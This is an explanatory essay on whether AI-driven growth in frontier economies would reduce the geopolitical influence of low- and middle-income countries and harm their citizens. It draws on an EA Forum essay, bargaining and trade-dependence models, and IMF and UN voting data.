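# Transformative AI, the geopolitical influence of the Global South, and the welfare of its citizens

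## The question and the argument behind it

A government's influence over other governments depends in good part on the size of its economy. A country with a large economy can pay for an army and an aid budget, and other countries want to sell to it. Artificial intelligence may greatly change the relative sizes of economies. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems. If those systems speed up growth there first, low- and middle-income countries will produce a smaller share of the world's output, and their governments will probably have less influence over richer ones. Whether their citizens would be worse off as a result is a separate question.

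One answer is that citizens of the Global South might lose rather little. Tax Geek, a pseudonymous writer on tax and public policy, suggested this in *How I expect TAI to impact developing countries*, posted on 18 October 2025 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) The point takes up a few sentences of a longer essay on jobs, taxes and trade. Tax Geek first argues that rich countries can get richer without making poor ones poorer, so long as total output grows, and then names lost geopolitical power as one way in which inequality probably would hurt poor countries. But Tax Geek doubts "how readily a country's geopolitical power translates into welfare for its general population", and adds that the Global South already has far less influence than its population would suggest, so losing more may not matter much to its citizens.

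Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Growth driven by AI lowers the relative power of developing countries, meaning their capabilities compared with those of other states.
2. A country's power translates only loosely into the welfare of its citizens.
3. Developing countries already have much less influence than their share of the world's population.
4. So a further loss of power may cost their citizens little.

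The second step is almost enough to support the conclusion by itself. If a government's influence abroad barely affects how its people live, it hardly matters how much influence it had to begin with. The third step is weaker support than it looks. It helps only if the influence these countries still have does little for their people, and someone who thinks power matters a lot could see the countries' limited influence as part of the reason those people are poor.

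Tax Geek offers all of this tentatively. Tax Geek posted the essay during Draft Amnesty Week, when Forum members publish unpolished drafts, and opens by warning that the author knows rich economies much better than poor ones and may have some facts wrong. The author also says that the claim about influence describes the world without defending it.

The claim covers roughly the next 10 to 20 years. It assumes that transformative AI arrives in that time but superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, does not, and that people keep about as much control over AI as they have now. It also assumes that the winners do not become much more generous or much better at coordinating, though they may share some benefits where sharing serves their own interests. Excluding superintelligence makes the conclusion easier to accept because it removes scenarios in which one state gains a lasting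 military hold over all the others. The assumption about generosity makes the conclusion harder to accept. If poor countries cannot count on gifts, they have to buy or bargain for what they get from rich ones, and one would expect influence to help in bargaining.

In a comment elsewhere on the Forum, Tax Geek, the essay's author, expects that AI will need major advances in robotics before it can displace more than about a fifth of current jobs in developed countries, and doubts that this could happen within ten years. Tax Geek concedes that these timelines are long by the standards of people who follow AI closely. A faster transition would leave poor countries less time to watch how richer ones cope, which is one of their advantages according to the essay.

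Another part of the EA Forum essay is in some tension with the relaxed view of influence. The author worries more about liberal democracies growing weaker than about inequality between countries in itself, because pressure from powerful democracies restrains some of the worst abuses in states that depend on oil and gas revenue. Qatar, for example, made some improvements to its labour laws after the public backlash around the 2022 World Cup, though it enforces them unevenly. If the author is right, geopolitical power does affect ordinary people's lives, but the power belongs to foreign governments and publics, and a migrant worker in Qatar benefits from it even though his own government has none.

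Other writers think the loss would be serious. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that limited bargaining power has already made these countries reliant on developed ones, and that further economic decline would deepen this dependence and hold back their development. Leicht warns in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries without frontier AI could keep growing and still have no say in the future others are building.

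### What the terms cover

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the usual definition of transformative AI, which is AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with several ways to qualify. AI might do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then transforms the world. It might perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at a cost similar to hiring people. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition. None of this requires a machine that can do everything a person can, so AI could be transformative without being artificial general intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

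Some economists define transformative AI more strictly. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) defines it as machines that can perform virtually all economically valuable work. The choice of definition affects the first step of the argument. If machines can do nearly all work, cheap labour, the main thing many poor countries have to sell, may lose much of its value, and those countries would lose income and power together. Karnofsky's broader definition also covers a world where AI transforms weapons or surveillance but leaves most jobs unchanged. In that world, a developing country could lose a great deal of power while its income stayed about the same. The broader definition is better for a question about power because it covers both possibilities.

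"Global South" is a loose name for low- and middle-income countries, and "developing countries" means much the same. Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 such countries and exclude China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore from the term. China is a middle-income country that also builds frontier AI, so a total that includes it could show the Global South gaining ground while nearly everyone else in the group was losing it. Excluding China, low- and middle-income countries have about 5.4 billion people and an average income of about $4,200 a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder.

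Citizen welfare means how well a country's people live. Income is the most convenient measure, but health, survival and physical security also count, and AI may make income a worse guide to them. Tax Geek points out that new technology tends to make things cheap, and cheap things add little to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output. Far more AI-generated art and video exists than ten years ago, but it adds very little to GDP. Status goods, which people want partly because others cannot have them, stay scarce and may make up a larger share of GDP. A country could then fall far behind in GDP but less far behind in what its people eat or which diseases they survive.

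### India, Vietnam and Mali

An early commenter on the EA Forum essay objected that Togo, Brazil and Indonesia have little in common as far as AI is concerned. Some developing countries have technology hubs and billionaires, while in others most people have no electricity. Tax Geek agreed and explained that most of the essay was written with lower-income countries in mind, mainly African ones, which narrows its claim considerably.

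India earns substantial export revenue from clerical work, programming and call centres, which it provides remotely and which AI is increasingly able to do. These services employ a small proportion of Indian workers but make up a much larger share of exports, so the immediate danger is more to the country's foreign earnings, and whatever standing they bring, than to most people's jobs. India also has influence to lose because it is the world's most populous country and has nuclear weapons. This makes it harder to apply the third step of the argument, that there is not much influence left to lose.

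Forecasts for Vietnam, which exports manufactured goods, conflict. The same reply to the essay predicted that richer Western consumers would buy more imports, and that Vietnam, which already has the factories, ports and power supply, would add robots and become rich fairly soon. *AI and the future of development* argues instead that automation may threaten export manufacturing in countries like Vietnam and Bangladesh by making low wages less important. The outcome depends largely on how good robots get at factory work, and how quickly. Coefficient Giving concedes that the case for a widening gap becomes much weaker if AI automates only cognitive tasks, because poorer countries have so many young workers and can specialise in physical tasks.

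Much of Mali's economy is farming and mining, so AI that works on text and software has little to automate there. This protects Malian workers for now, but it also means the country mostly misses the first productivity gains. Poor countries have usually grown rich by starting with low-wage manufacturing for export and moving up from there. In the longer term, robots in richer countries could remove that first step before Mali has taken it. Mali has very little geopolitical influence, so it is close to the case the argument was made for. Its people are also poor enough that a small loss of income would hurt them badly.

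### Absolute and relative loss

A country can grow richer while falling further behind others, as Mali has. In 1800 income per person in Britain was about 5 times what it was in Mali, and today it is about 25 times. According to a note in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, the modern figure adjusts for differences in local prices (at market exchange rates the gap is more like 45 to 50 times), and the 1800 figure is a rough estimate for West Africa as a whole. The ratio grew fivefold, but British incomes grew by much more than that, so Malian incomes must have risen too.

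The same thing can happen to a country's share of world output. Suppose a country produces 1 unit out of a world total of 100, and later produces 2 out of 400. Its share has halved, from 1% to 0.5%, but if its population is unchanged, its people are twice as rich on average. Power depends on the share because it is relative to other countries, while most of welfare depends on the amount. So the argument's first step can be true without anybody becoming poorer.

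People can also be worse off than they might have been. In the central scenario of Coefficient Giving's growth model, developing countries start using AI in production ten years after the frontier economies do. Everyone eventually gains enormously, but after 25 years average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. If influence helps a government get technology sooner, losing influence could greatly harm its citizens by this standard, even if their living standards rose every year. The argument is much easier to defend if "worse off" means worse off than today.

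A relative loss can also become an absolute one. Tax Geek notes that richer countries may outbid poorer ones for food, energy and minerals, and that the outcome depends on how far AI expands their supply. A weaker bargaining position might have a similar effect if it forced a country to accept worse prices or harsher loan terms. However, many useful things reach poor countries without closing the gap with richer ones. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) gives the example of M-Pesa, a mobile payment service in East Africa, which reduced poverty and helped households through bad times. The evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is considerably weaker. New vaccines and hardier crops from AI might likewise improve people's lives without changing how countries rank by income.

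How much a given loss matters depends on who bears it. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, which means that a given percentage change in income matters equally to everyone and a given number of dollars matters more to the poor. Take an extra $1,000 a year, for someone living on $1,000 and for someone living on $50,000:

ln(2,000 / 1,000) ≈ 0.69, and ln(51,000 / 50,000) ≈ 0.02

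The poorer person gains about 35 times as much welfare from the same amount of money. The formula is a simplification. For example, it leaves out that people may mind being poorer than others, in which case falling further behind harms them directly.

Coefficient Giving makes this assumption when it values a 1% rise in one person's income for one year at 500 units of welfare, whoever the person is. Its valuation helps show how small an effect would have to be to count as "little" in the argument's last step. If weaker influence lowered the incomes of all 5.4 billion people in developing countries outside China by 1% for one year, the loss would be 2.7 trillion units, equivalent by the funder's own valuation to about 800,000 lives. Nobody has shown that lost influence would lower incomes by 1%, but a loss of that size would be a very large harm even though it would be hard to detect in economic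 data.

The logarithm also raises a difficulty for the third step. If influence works like income, the first few units are worth the most, so a government with very little should be especially anxious to keep what it has. The low starting point is reassuring only if influence works differently, perhaps by doing nothing for a country until it has enough to change a decision.

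## What it means for one country to have power over another

"Power" has more than one meaning in the argument that poor countries would lose little by losing it. The argument's first step is about resources (output, weapons and population), because AI-driven growth would give frontier economies more of these relative to everyone else. Its third step is about influence, the degree to which a government changes what other states or international bodies do. Abungu and colleagues worry mostly about bargaining power, the ability to get a larger share of the gains from an agreement. Leicht fears that some countries will have no say in the future others are building, and part of that worry is about who sets the rules on matters like trade, patents and technical standards, since those rules shape every later bargain.

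A country can have one of these without the others. India has large resources in total, but its people need most of them. Singapore is rich but too small to set the trade rules it follows. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sells cobalt and copper that other countries want. Whether this helps it in a negotiation depends on where else the buyers could get these metals and on what the Congo would do without those buyers.

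Iran has more influence than the size of its economy suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, uses this year's war with Iran to illustrate power over chokepoints, since Iran can control the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20% of the world's oil supply. This influence is narrow, because a country that can stop ships can't easily use that power to get others to adopt rules it likes. It is also expensive for the region that uses it. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) models twelve such passages and finds that at every one, a disruption costs the exporting side a larger share of GDP than it costs the importing side. At one passage, the average loss is about 25% of GDP for exporters and 5.3% for importers.

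### Total output and what is left over

Total output is the usual measure of a country's resources, but it overstates the resources of countries with many poor people. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that the standard indicators add up a country's wealth and military assets without deducting what it pays to police, protect and serve its population. A country's net resources are what remains after those costs, and it can use them abroad. Beckley points out that China lost the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century even though it had more than twice Britain's GDP and defence budget, and an army of 800,000 against the 7,000 troops Britain sent.

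As a rough stand-in for net resources, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Since GDP is population times income per person, the index comes to

population × (income per person)²

A country of 100 million people who earn $20,000 each has the same GDP as a country of 1 billion who earn $2,000 each, but its index is ten times as high. Squaring income also makes uneven growth matter more. If incomes quadruple in a frontier economy and double in a developing one while populations stay the same, the ratio between their outputs doubles, but the ratio between their net resources quadruples. So if Beckley is right, forecasts of GDP shares understate how much power developing countries would lose.

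The formula probably overcorrects, though. India has well over 200 times as many people as Singapore, but Singapore's average income is more than 30 times India's at market exchange rates, so the index puts Singapore several times ahead. That ranking seems unlikely to be a good guide in any dispute.

The index is also a poor tool for testing whether power makes citizens better off. Income per person enters it twice, so a comparison of countries would show that powerful ones have richer citizens, whether or not power had benefited those citizens. The accounting behind the index also counts food and medical care for a poor population as costs, so a government could increase its net resources for a while by spending less on its people.

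### Dependence on a trading partner

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives a country power over a partner that would find that trade hard to replace. This kind of power depends much less on the total size of a country's resources. Any government can threaten to stop trade across its borders, and the threat is credible if the other side would lose much more than the side making it. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, restate Hirschman's point by saying that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could find substitutes, both for what it buys and for the customers it sells to.

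In the classic case, Germany in the 1930s became the main market for the farm produce of several southeastern European countries and their main supplier of industrial goods. Germany spread its own trade among them, so each country depended on Germany far more than Germany depended on it.

This kind of dependence is partly a side effect of economic success. A country can't be threatened with the loss of trade that doesn't benefit it. A developing country that grows rich by selling to one large customer also becomes more vulnerable to pressure from that customer. Its people may still be better off than if it had stayed poor and independent, at least until the customer uses the threat of ending trade.

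### How alternatives divide the gains

A simple model from the mathematician John Nash shows how dependence affects what each side gets. Two parties can create something of value by agreeing, and each has an outside option, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. If they bargain equally well, then

own payoff = own outside option + half of the remaining surplus

where the remaining surplus is the total value minus both outside options. Suppose the total is 100 and each side could get 20 alone. The remaining surplus is 60, so each gets 20 + 30 = 50.

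If the stronger side's outside option then rises to 60 and the weaker side's falls to 10, the remaining surplus is 30, and the weaker side gets 10 + 15 = 25. That is half its previous payoff, although the agreement is worth as much as before.

AI may also make the agreement more valuable. Suppose its total value grows to 400, with outside options of 240 and 20. The remaining surplus is 140, so the weaker side gets 20 + 70 = 90. Its share has fallen from 50% in the original case to 22.5%, but its payoff has risen from 50 to 90.

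Under this rule, a party's payoff equals half of the total, plus half of the amount by which its outside option exceeds the other side's. A weaker country therefore loses in absolute terms only if the gap between the outside options grows by more than the total. In the last example, the total grew by 300 and the gap by 220, so the weaker side gained half of the difference, or 40.

This holds only while both sides can gain from an agreement. If the stronger side's outside option rose to 390, the two outside options would add up to 410, more than the 400 the sides could share by agreeing. The weaker side would be left with its own 20, less than half of what it had at the start. A rich country might reach this point if AI and robots could make at home nearly everything it used to buy from a poorer one. The poorer country would then be worse off than if it were still trading on bad terms.

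The equal split is an assumption, and a government that urgently needs money may well settle for less than half. The payoff also goes to the country as a whole, or to whoever signs the deal, and the model does not show how much of it reaches citizens.

### Measuring dependence by imports

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, a working paper they revised in March 2026, build a measure of power on this bargaining rule. In their model countries place orders for imports and a dispute may then break out between two of them. One threatens to withhold its exports of some good, and the other can threaten the same in return. Neither carries out the threat, because they strike a bargain first, but the side that would suffer more has to make concessions. The power of country A over country B is

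the sum over all goods of (B's dependence on A − A's dependence on B) ÷ trade elasticity

B's dependence on A for a good is the share of B's total imports made up of that good bought from A. A good's trade elasticity is high when buyers can easily switch to other suppliers. If medicines from A made up 10% of B's imports and had an elasticity of 2, they would add 5 percentage points to A's power over B. The same amount of clothing, with an elasticity of 10, would add only 1 point.

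Liu and Yang calculate this from trade data for about 200 countries between 2001 and 2021. The result is only loosely correlated (0.45) with the difference in GDP between two countries. Taiwan, for example, has more power over many countries than its size or total exports would suggest, because of its semiconductors.

Liu and Yang then compare this measure of power with about 6.7 million dealings between governments, such as appeals for cooperation and ministerial talks, which a computer system extracted from newspaper reports. When power between two countries becomes one standard deviation more unequal than is usual for that pair, their dealings increase by about 38% the following year on average, or about 19% for the median. To check that the diplomacy was not causing the trade, they predict each change in power from what a country imported before 2000 and how its suppliers' exports to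 the world grew later, and the effect remains. It also remains when they leave out every pair that includes the United States, China or Russia. Goods that are hard to replace have the largest effect, as Hirschman would have expected.

More meetings do not necessarily mean more influence, however. Liu and Yang say they can't judge the outcomes, because nobody observes what would have happened if the two governments had not talked. Dependent countries might make major concessions, or they might talk a lot and give up very little. Their first finding is consistent with both, so it does not show whether weaker countries end up worse off.

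The second finding is that countries increase their power over a partner when relations with it worsen, which suggests that governments act as if dependence matters. Liu and Yang study close elections that changed the party in power in one country, and so changed its relations with others for reasons those others did not control. A fall of one standard deviation in political alignment was enough to move a country from the median level of power over its partner to the 85th percentile. The other countries gained this power mainly by importing less from the country that had held the election, which reduced their own exposure.

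Governments evidently think this exposure is worth paying to avoid, since they switch away from preferred suppliers even though doing so usually costs money. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) argue in *The Fragmentation Paradox* that reducing dependence on a rival may let a country concede less to keep the peace, but also gives both sides less reason to hold back in a crisis.

### Measuring dependence by what each side would lose

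In a paper that first appeared in July 2026, Bhattathiripad and Veetil directly estimate what each country would lose if trade between the two stopped. They use a 2022 table of who buys what from whom, covering 80 economies and 50 industries, and cut the links between one pair of countries at a time, 3,160 pairs in all. They assume that buyers and sellers turn to their other partners but can't replace 30% of the displaced trade. In the model, a factory short of one input can't make up for it with more of another, so shortages spread to its customers. The country that loses the smaller share of its economic activity has power over the other.

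In each of these pairs the first country is the weaker side:

| Pair | Weaker side's loss | Stronger side's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam and China | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| Mexico and the United States | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Singapore and China | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| India and the United States | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| China and the United States | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| India and China | 1.2% | 0.2% |

In the median pair, the weaker side loses 4.4 times as large a share as the stronger side. India is the stronger side in 73 of its 79 relationships, but not in those with the United States and China, which matter most to it. Although Singapore is wealthy, it is much more exposed to China than India is, because its trade is so large relative to its economy.

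The larger economy is the stronger side in 94% of pairs, which seems to support the first step of the argument about AI. If frontier economies grow much faster than others, a given loss of trade becomes a smaller fraction of what they produce, and they can more easily threaten to stop trading.

But this depends on measuring losses as percentages. In dollars, the losses of the two countries in the median pair differ by a factor of only about 1.3, even though one economy is about 5 times the size of the other. The right measure depends on what the countries are bargaining over. Liu and Yang suggest that percentages suit concessions whose burden grows with the size of the economy, such as giving up intellectual property, and that absolute amounts may suit a fixed payment of money. If welfare follows the logarithm of income, percentages better reflect how much a country's people would suffer.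 But a finance minister negotiating a fixed payment might reasonably think in dollars, in which case a partner's growth would not by itself make it much stronger in the negotiation.

The two papers disagree about whether China or the United States has power over the other. By Liu and Yang's measure, China had power over the United States from 2001 to 2020, despite its smaller GDP, because Americans bought so much from China. Bhattathiripad and Veetil put the United States ahead. They count lost customers as well as lost supplies, and about three fifths of China's loss comes from sales it could no longer make. Liu and Yang leave such losses out of their main measure because in their model an exporter can move its workers to other jobs. That assumption seems optimistic for a poor country with one big export, at least in the first year or two.

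Neither method handles a single vital mineral very well. In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China stopped exporting certain critical minerals to Japan. Japan got about 87% of its supply from China and was more exposed to losing these minerals than any other product. Yet when Bhattathiripad and Veetil calculate the losses from ending all trade between the two countries that year, they find the relationship almost balanced, with China slightly weaker.

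The same problem affects the estimate for the Congo. A complete break with China would reduce the Congo's economic activity by about 9% and China's by almost nothing, partly because China supplies much of what Congolese mines need to operate. But the model treats all sellers within an industry as interchangeable, and it has only 50 industries, so cobalt is grouped with other ores. It therefore probably understates how much pressure the Congo could exert by withholding only cobalt, though the Congo would have to go without the revenue for longer than buyers could go without the metal.

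To test their measure, Bhattathiripad and Veetil collected 36 decisions to start trade sanctions between 1998 and 2022. The country or group that imposed the sanctions was the stronger side in 32 of them. In a larger database the figure was 170 out of 185, and 94 out of 109 after they excluded cases involving the United States or China as senders. So the measure is good at identifying who coerces whom. It doesn't measure whether the target gave in, and a target that refuses keeps its policy even if it loses some income. Hillingdon and Scaramozzino (2026) also note that trade under sanctions rarely disappears and is mostly rerouted through third countries, which should make the long-run losses smaller than these short-run estimates.

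### Force, finance and rules

Both measures look only at trade and leave out much of what makes a country powerful. Matteo Iacoviello, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, made this objection to an early version of Liu and Yang's paper in *Discussion of "International Power"* (2025). He remarked that the United States has power over many Western countries through NATO and foreign aid, and that this has little to do with its trade balance. He would also count the supply of critical military technology and shared membership of international organisations. A country may give way to an ally because it needs protection, which import data would not show.

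Finance is another omission. The Carnegie Endowment describes the United States as the world's most prominent capital market, which governments and companies everywhere rely on to raise money. Losing access to lenders could hurt a poor country with debts to refinance more than losing an export market would. Different kinds of power also seem to reinforce each other. Liu and Yang find that unequal trade has a stronger effect on diplomacy when the two countries also differ greatly in military spending, or when one has lent money to the other's government. A frontier economy that pulled ahead in trade, finance and military spending might therefore gain more power than one would predict from any single measure.

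Weak countries can sometimes make up for their size by acting together, but measures that look at one pair of countries at a time tend to miss this. Liu and Yang find that the European Union's power over other countries, such as China, changes substantially when they treat its members as a single country. Small exporters that negotiated jointly would be harder to replace than any one of them, provided none made a separate deal.

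Rules work differently from threats because they change countries' outside options before bargaining begins. If a trade agreement forbids its members to single out one country for higher tariffs, a large importer can't use that threat against a small exporter. A patent rule may leave a poor country with one legal supplier of a medicine when it might have had five. Trade flows would not measure the rule-writer's power in either case, and a poor country may benefit for decades from a good rule it had no part in making. Votes in international bodies are the easiest part of the power to make rules to count.

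## Influence compared with share of world population

Part of the case for thinking that developing countries would lose little is that they already have much less influence than their share of the world's people. Votes offer one way to check this. A country's representation ratio in an international body is

share of votes ÷ share of world population

A ratio of 1 means a country has as many votes per person as the world average, and a ratio of 0.5 means it has half as many. The table gives ratios for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and for the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote.

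| | Share of world population | Share of IMF votes | Ratio at the IMF | Ratio in the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 16.5% | 3.9 | 0.12 |
| China | 17.3% | 6.1% | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| India | 17.9% | 2.6% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.3% | 4.6% | 0.30 | 1.5 |

DataReportal's *Digital 2026* gives UN-based populations for the four countries at the end of 2025, and Macrotrends' *Sub-Saharan Africa Population (1950-2025)* gives the figure for sub-Saharan Africa. The world population is about 8.2 billion. The vote shares of India, Nigeria and sub-Saharan Africa are calculated from the countries' IMF quotas.

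The claim easily holds at the IMF, where the United States has about 22 times as many votes per person as Nigeria. Some gaps between countries are far wider. The ratio of vote share to population share is about 0.05 for Ethiopia, which has about 135 million people, and about 35 for Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000. Woodward complained in *IMF Voting Reform* (2007) that Luxembourg had twice as many votes as Ethiopia. Luxembourg now has more than three times as many.

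### How the IMF assigns votes

Each member pays the IMF a subscription called a quota, which affects how much it can borrow. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, worth about $1.36 each in March 2026. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, and every member also gets the same number of basic votes, currently about 1,450. According to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026), Ethiopia's quota is 300.7 million SDRs. That gives it 3,007 votes, and basic votes bring the total to 4,459, or 0.09% of all votes.

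Basic votes help regions with many small states. Sub-Saharan Africa has 45 members and gets more than a quarter of its votes this way, which is partly why its ratio is higher than India's. At the IMF's founding, basic votes made up 11.3% of the total. Woodward recounts that they had shrunk to 2.1% by 2007, because quotas had grown 37-fold while membership had only quadrupled. A reform agreed in 2008 raised them to 5.5% and fixed them at that share. Doubling it would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about 4.6% of the votes to about 5.7%. Bretton Woods Project (2025), which campaigns for reform of these institutions, argues that even tripling basic votes at the World Bank would leave the rich countries in charge.

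The other 94.5% of votes follow quotas, for which the IMF has had this formula since 2008:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Openness measures a country's trade and financial flows with the rest of the world, variability measures how much those flows fluctuate, and reserves are the country's official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The formula does not include population. Its exponent slightly favours small economies, because a country whose figures are 100 times another's gets only about 79 times as much.

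The formula is a starting point for negotiation, and members have often departed from it because they are reluctant to give up votes. China's share of votes has lagged behind its share of world output since the 1980s. A reform that members agreed to in 2010 raised China's share of votes from 3.7% to about 6.1%, but it took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress delayed its approval.

The latest review of quotas, the sixteenth, has also been delayed. In December 2023 the members approved a 50% increase in every quota, which would raise the total from about 476 billion SDRs to 716 billion. Governments must then consent individually, and the IMF has repeatedly extended the deadline, most recently to 15 November 2026. In mid-October the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

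The increase would leave the ratios in the table almost unchanged because every quota would rise by the same percentage. Developing countries still want it. In April the G-24 (2026), which negotiates for them, called on members to complete the review on time to strengthen the IMF's capital base. Developing countries seem to care about how much the IMF can lend as well as who controls it.

Shares might change in the seventeenth review. The US says any shift should follow members' relative weight in the world economy and use a new formula. That could give India more votes. Sub-Saharan Africa could lose some, because it produces only about 2% of world output at market exchange rates, less than half its share of votes. If AI shifted output towards frontier economies, a formula based on output would eventually shift votes towards them.

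### What votes cost rich and poor countries

Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, compare voting rules using a dataset of more than 60 international organisations, from the League of Nations in 1920 to the UN, the IMF and the regional development banks in 2024. The dataset records who paid, who voted and who received money. Much of this data did not exist in usable form, so they digitised old financial reports, including UN accounts from before 2013.

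If countries are ranked by income per person and divided into five groups, each with a fifth of the world's people, the richest group, labelled high-income, holds close to 70% of IMF votes. Its representation ratio, which is its share of votes divided by its share of population, is about 3.5. The other four groups together have 30% of the votes and a ratio of just under 0.4. China is in the second-richest group, so the poorest countries have a lower ratio than this average.

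Druschke and Nievas also report that a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times as much voting power as a citizen of a poorer one. A 70-30 split would give a gap of only about 9 to 1, so they presumably compare the richest group with only a poorer part of the rest of the world. Global Justice Project's *Chapter 3. The Global Justice Platform* puts the gap at about 16 to 1 between Europe, North America and Oceania on one side and sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia on the other. The size of the gap depends on how countries are grouped.

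Druschke and Nievas report that, to obtain 1% of IMF votes, countries in the poorest fifth have to contribute about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as countries in the richest fifth. They conclude that rich countries get influence cheaply. But much of the difference reflects the small size of poor countries' economies, because a quota-based vote has the same price for every country, and that price is a larger share of a smaller GDP.

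Their finding that poorer countries have paid in more capital as a share of GDP is better evidence of an unfair burden. But members can pay about three quarters of a quota in their own currency, so it costs them less than a tax of the same size would. Votes also follow quotas, so countries that pay in more relative to GDP get more votes relative to GDP. Poor countries have too few votes for their populations, but on average they have more than their output alone would give them.

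### The General Assembly and the Security Council

India's ratio is lower in the General Assembly than at the IMF, while sub-Saharan Africa has a larger share of the votes than of the world's population. Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 developing countries outside China. These countries account for about two thirds of both the Assembly's members and the world's population, so their joint ratio is close to 1.

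The General Assembly has little power over what people in those countries care about most, though. Most of its resolutions are not binding, and as the Global Justice Project points out, it has no significant budgetary power. It does decide how to divide the UN's costs among members. The minimum share each member had to pay was once trivial for most countries but heavy for the smallest economies. In 1989 the ten members with the lowest GDP paid about 17 times as large a share of their GDP as the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies. The Assembly cut the minimum in stages, most sharply in 1998, from 0.01% of the budget to 0.001%. Druschke and Nievas credit the cuts to small states' equal votes. The cuts helped, but a country paying the minimum saved only roughly $100,000 a year on the UN's regular budget.

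The United States also got its dues reduced. The UN caps the share of its budget that any one country pays, and in practice only the United States has benefited. Other members strongly opposed the cap, but the United States, with one vote in 193, got it largely through political pressure.

The Security Council can authorise force and impose binding sanctions. Substantive decisions need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. These five countries have about a quarter of the world's people, but most of them live in China. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia has a permanent seat. The other ten members serve two-year terms without a veto. They tend to receive more aid while they serve, which suggests that donors value their votes.

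### Why a vote share is not influence

Suppose three countries have 49, 48 and 3 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so the smallest country is as useful a partner as either of the others. If a decision needs 60 votes instead, the two large countries have to agree and the small one never makes a difference. The small country also loses its influence if the threshold stays at 51 but the largest country gains two votes from the middle one, because the largest can then pass anything alone. The small country has 3% of the votes in all three cases, but it has as much influence as the others in the first case and none in the other two.

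Researchers measure a member's voting power by counting how often its vote would turn a losing side into a winning one. Woodward cites a 2003 analysis by Dennis Leech and Robert Leech, which found that the United States had 17.1% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors but 20.4% of the voting power. Every other member had a smaller share of the voting power than of the votes.

This counts ordinary decisions and blocking ones together, but the United States has the most influence when it wants to block something. The most important IMF decisions, such as changing quotas or creating new SDRs, need 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% can block them. Only the United States has that much. It would lose its veto if its share fell by another 1.5 percentage points, which the Global Justice Project predicts will happen as poorer economies catch up. Faster American growth from AI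 would make this less likely.

The United States can veto quota changes and the creation of SDRs, but it can't pass them without many other votes. Developing countries could also block such decisions if they voted together. China, India and all of sub-Saharan Africa have about 13.3% of the votes, and adding Brazil's 2.2% would take them past 15%. But this would require 48 governments to vote the same way, while the United States can block a decision alone.

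An Executive Board of 25 directors handles day-to-day business. The largest members have a director each, and most others share one. Ethiopia shares one with 16 other African countries, which together have 1.40% of the votes. A director has to cast all of a group's votes the same way, so a country that disagrees with the majority of its group has no effect on the outcome. Leech and Leech estimated that this left 41 countries, 38 of them developing, with no voting power on the Board.

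In 2024 the IMF gave sub-Saharan Africa a third seat on the Board but no more votes. Woodward described directors who represented 20 or more countries as so busy with those countries' loans and reviews that they had little time for general policy. A rich country's director had fewer such duties and usually more technical support from home. The extra seat may still help by spreading this work among more directors. *Global justice and political decision-making processes* (Hilbrich 2019) makes a similar point about the World Trade Organization, where every member formally has a vote but wealthy members can send more negotiators and offer other countries economic incentives.

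A representation ratio is only a rough guide to influence. It leaves out details such as vetoes, shared directors and small delegations, which give most developing countries less influence than the ratio suggests.

### Whether population is the right yardstick

Calling a ratio of 0.15 too low assumes that votes should be proportional to population. Other ways of assigning votes give very different results. For every vote the United States has, India has 0.16 at the IMF and 1 in the General Assembly. India would have about 2 if votes were proportional to the square root of population, and 4.2 if they were proportional to population.

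One person, one vote has the simplest justification: everybody's interests count equally. But it leaves small countries with almost no votes, and the Global Justice Project notes that international organisations have virtually never used it. If the IMF adopted it and kept its 85% rule, India and China would each have a veto and the United States would not. It is also less democratic than it sounds, because governments would cast the votes. A dictator of a large country would gain many votes, possibly without any benefit to the people living there.

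Giving each state one vote treats governments as equals and protects small countries from large ones, but it also gives a citizen of Luxembourg about 2,000 times as much weight as a citizen of India. Rich countries also tend to keep large sums of money out of bodies that vote this way, so an equal vote may carry less influence than it appears to.

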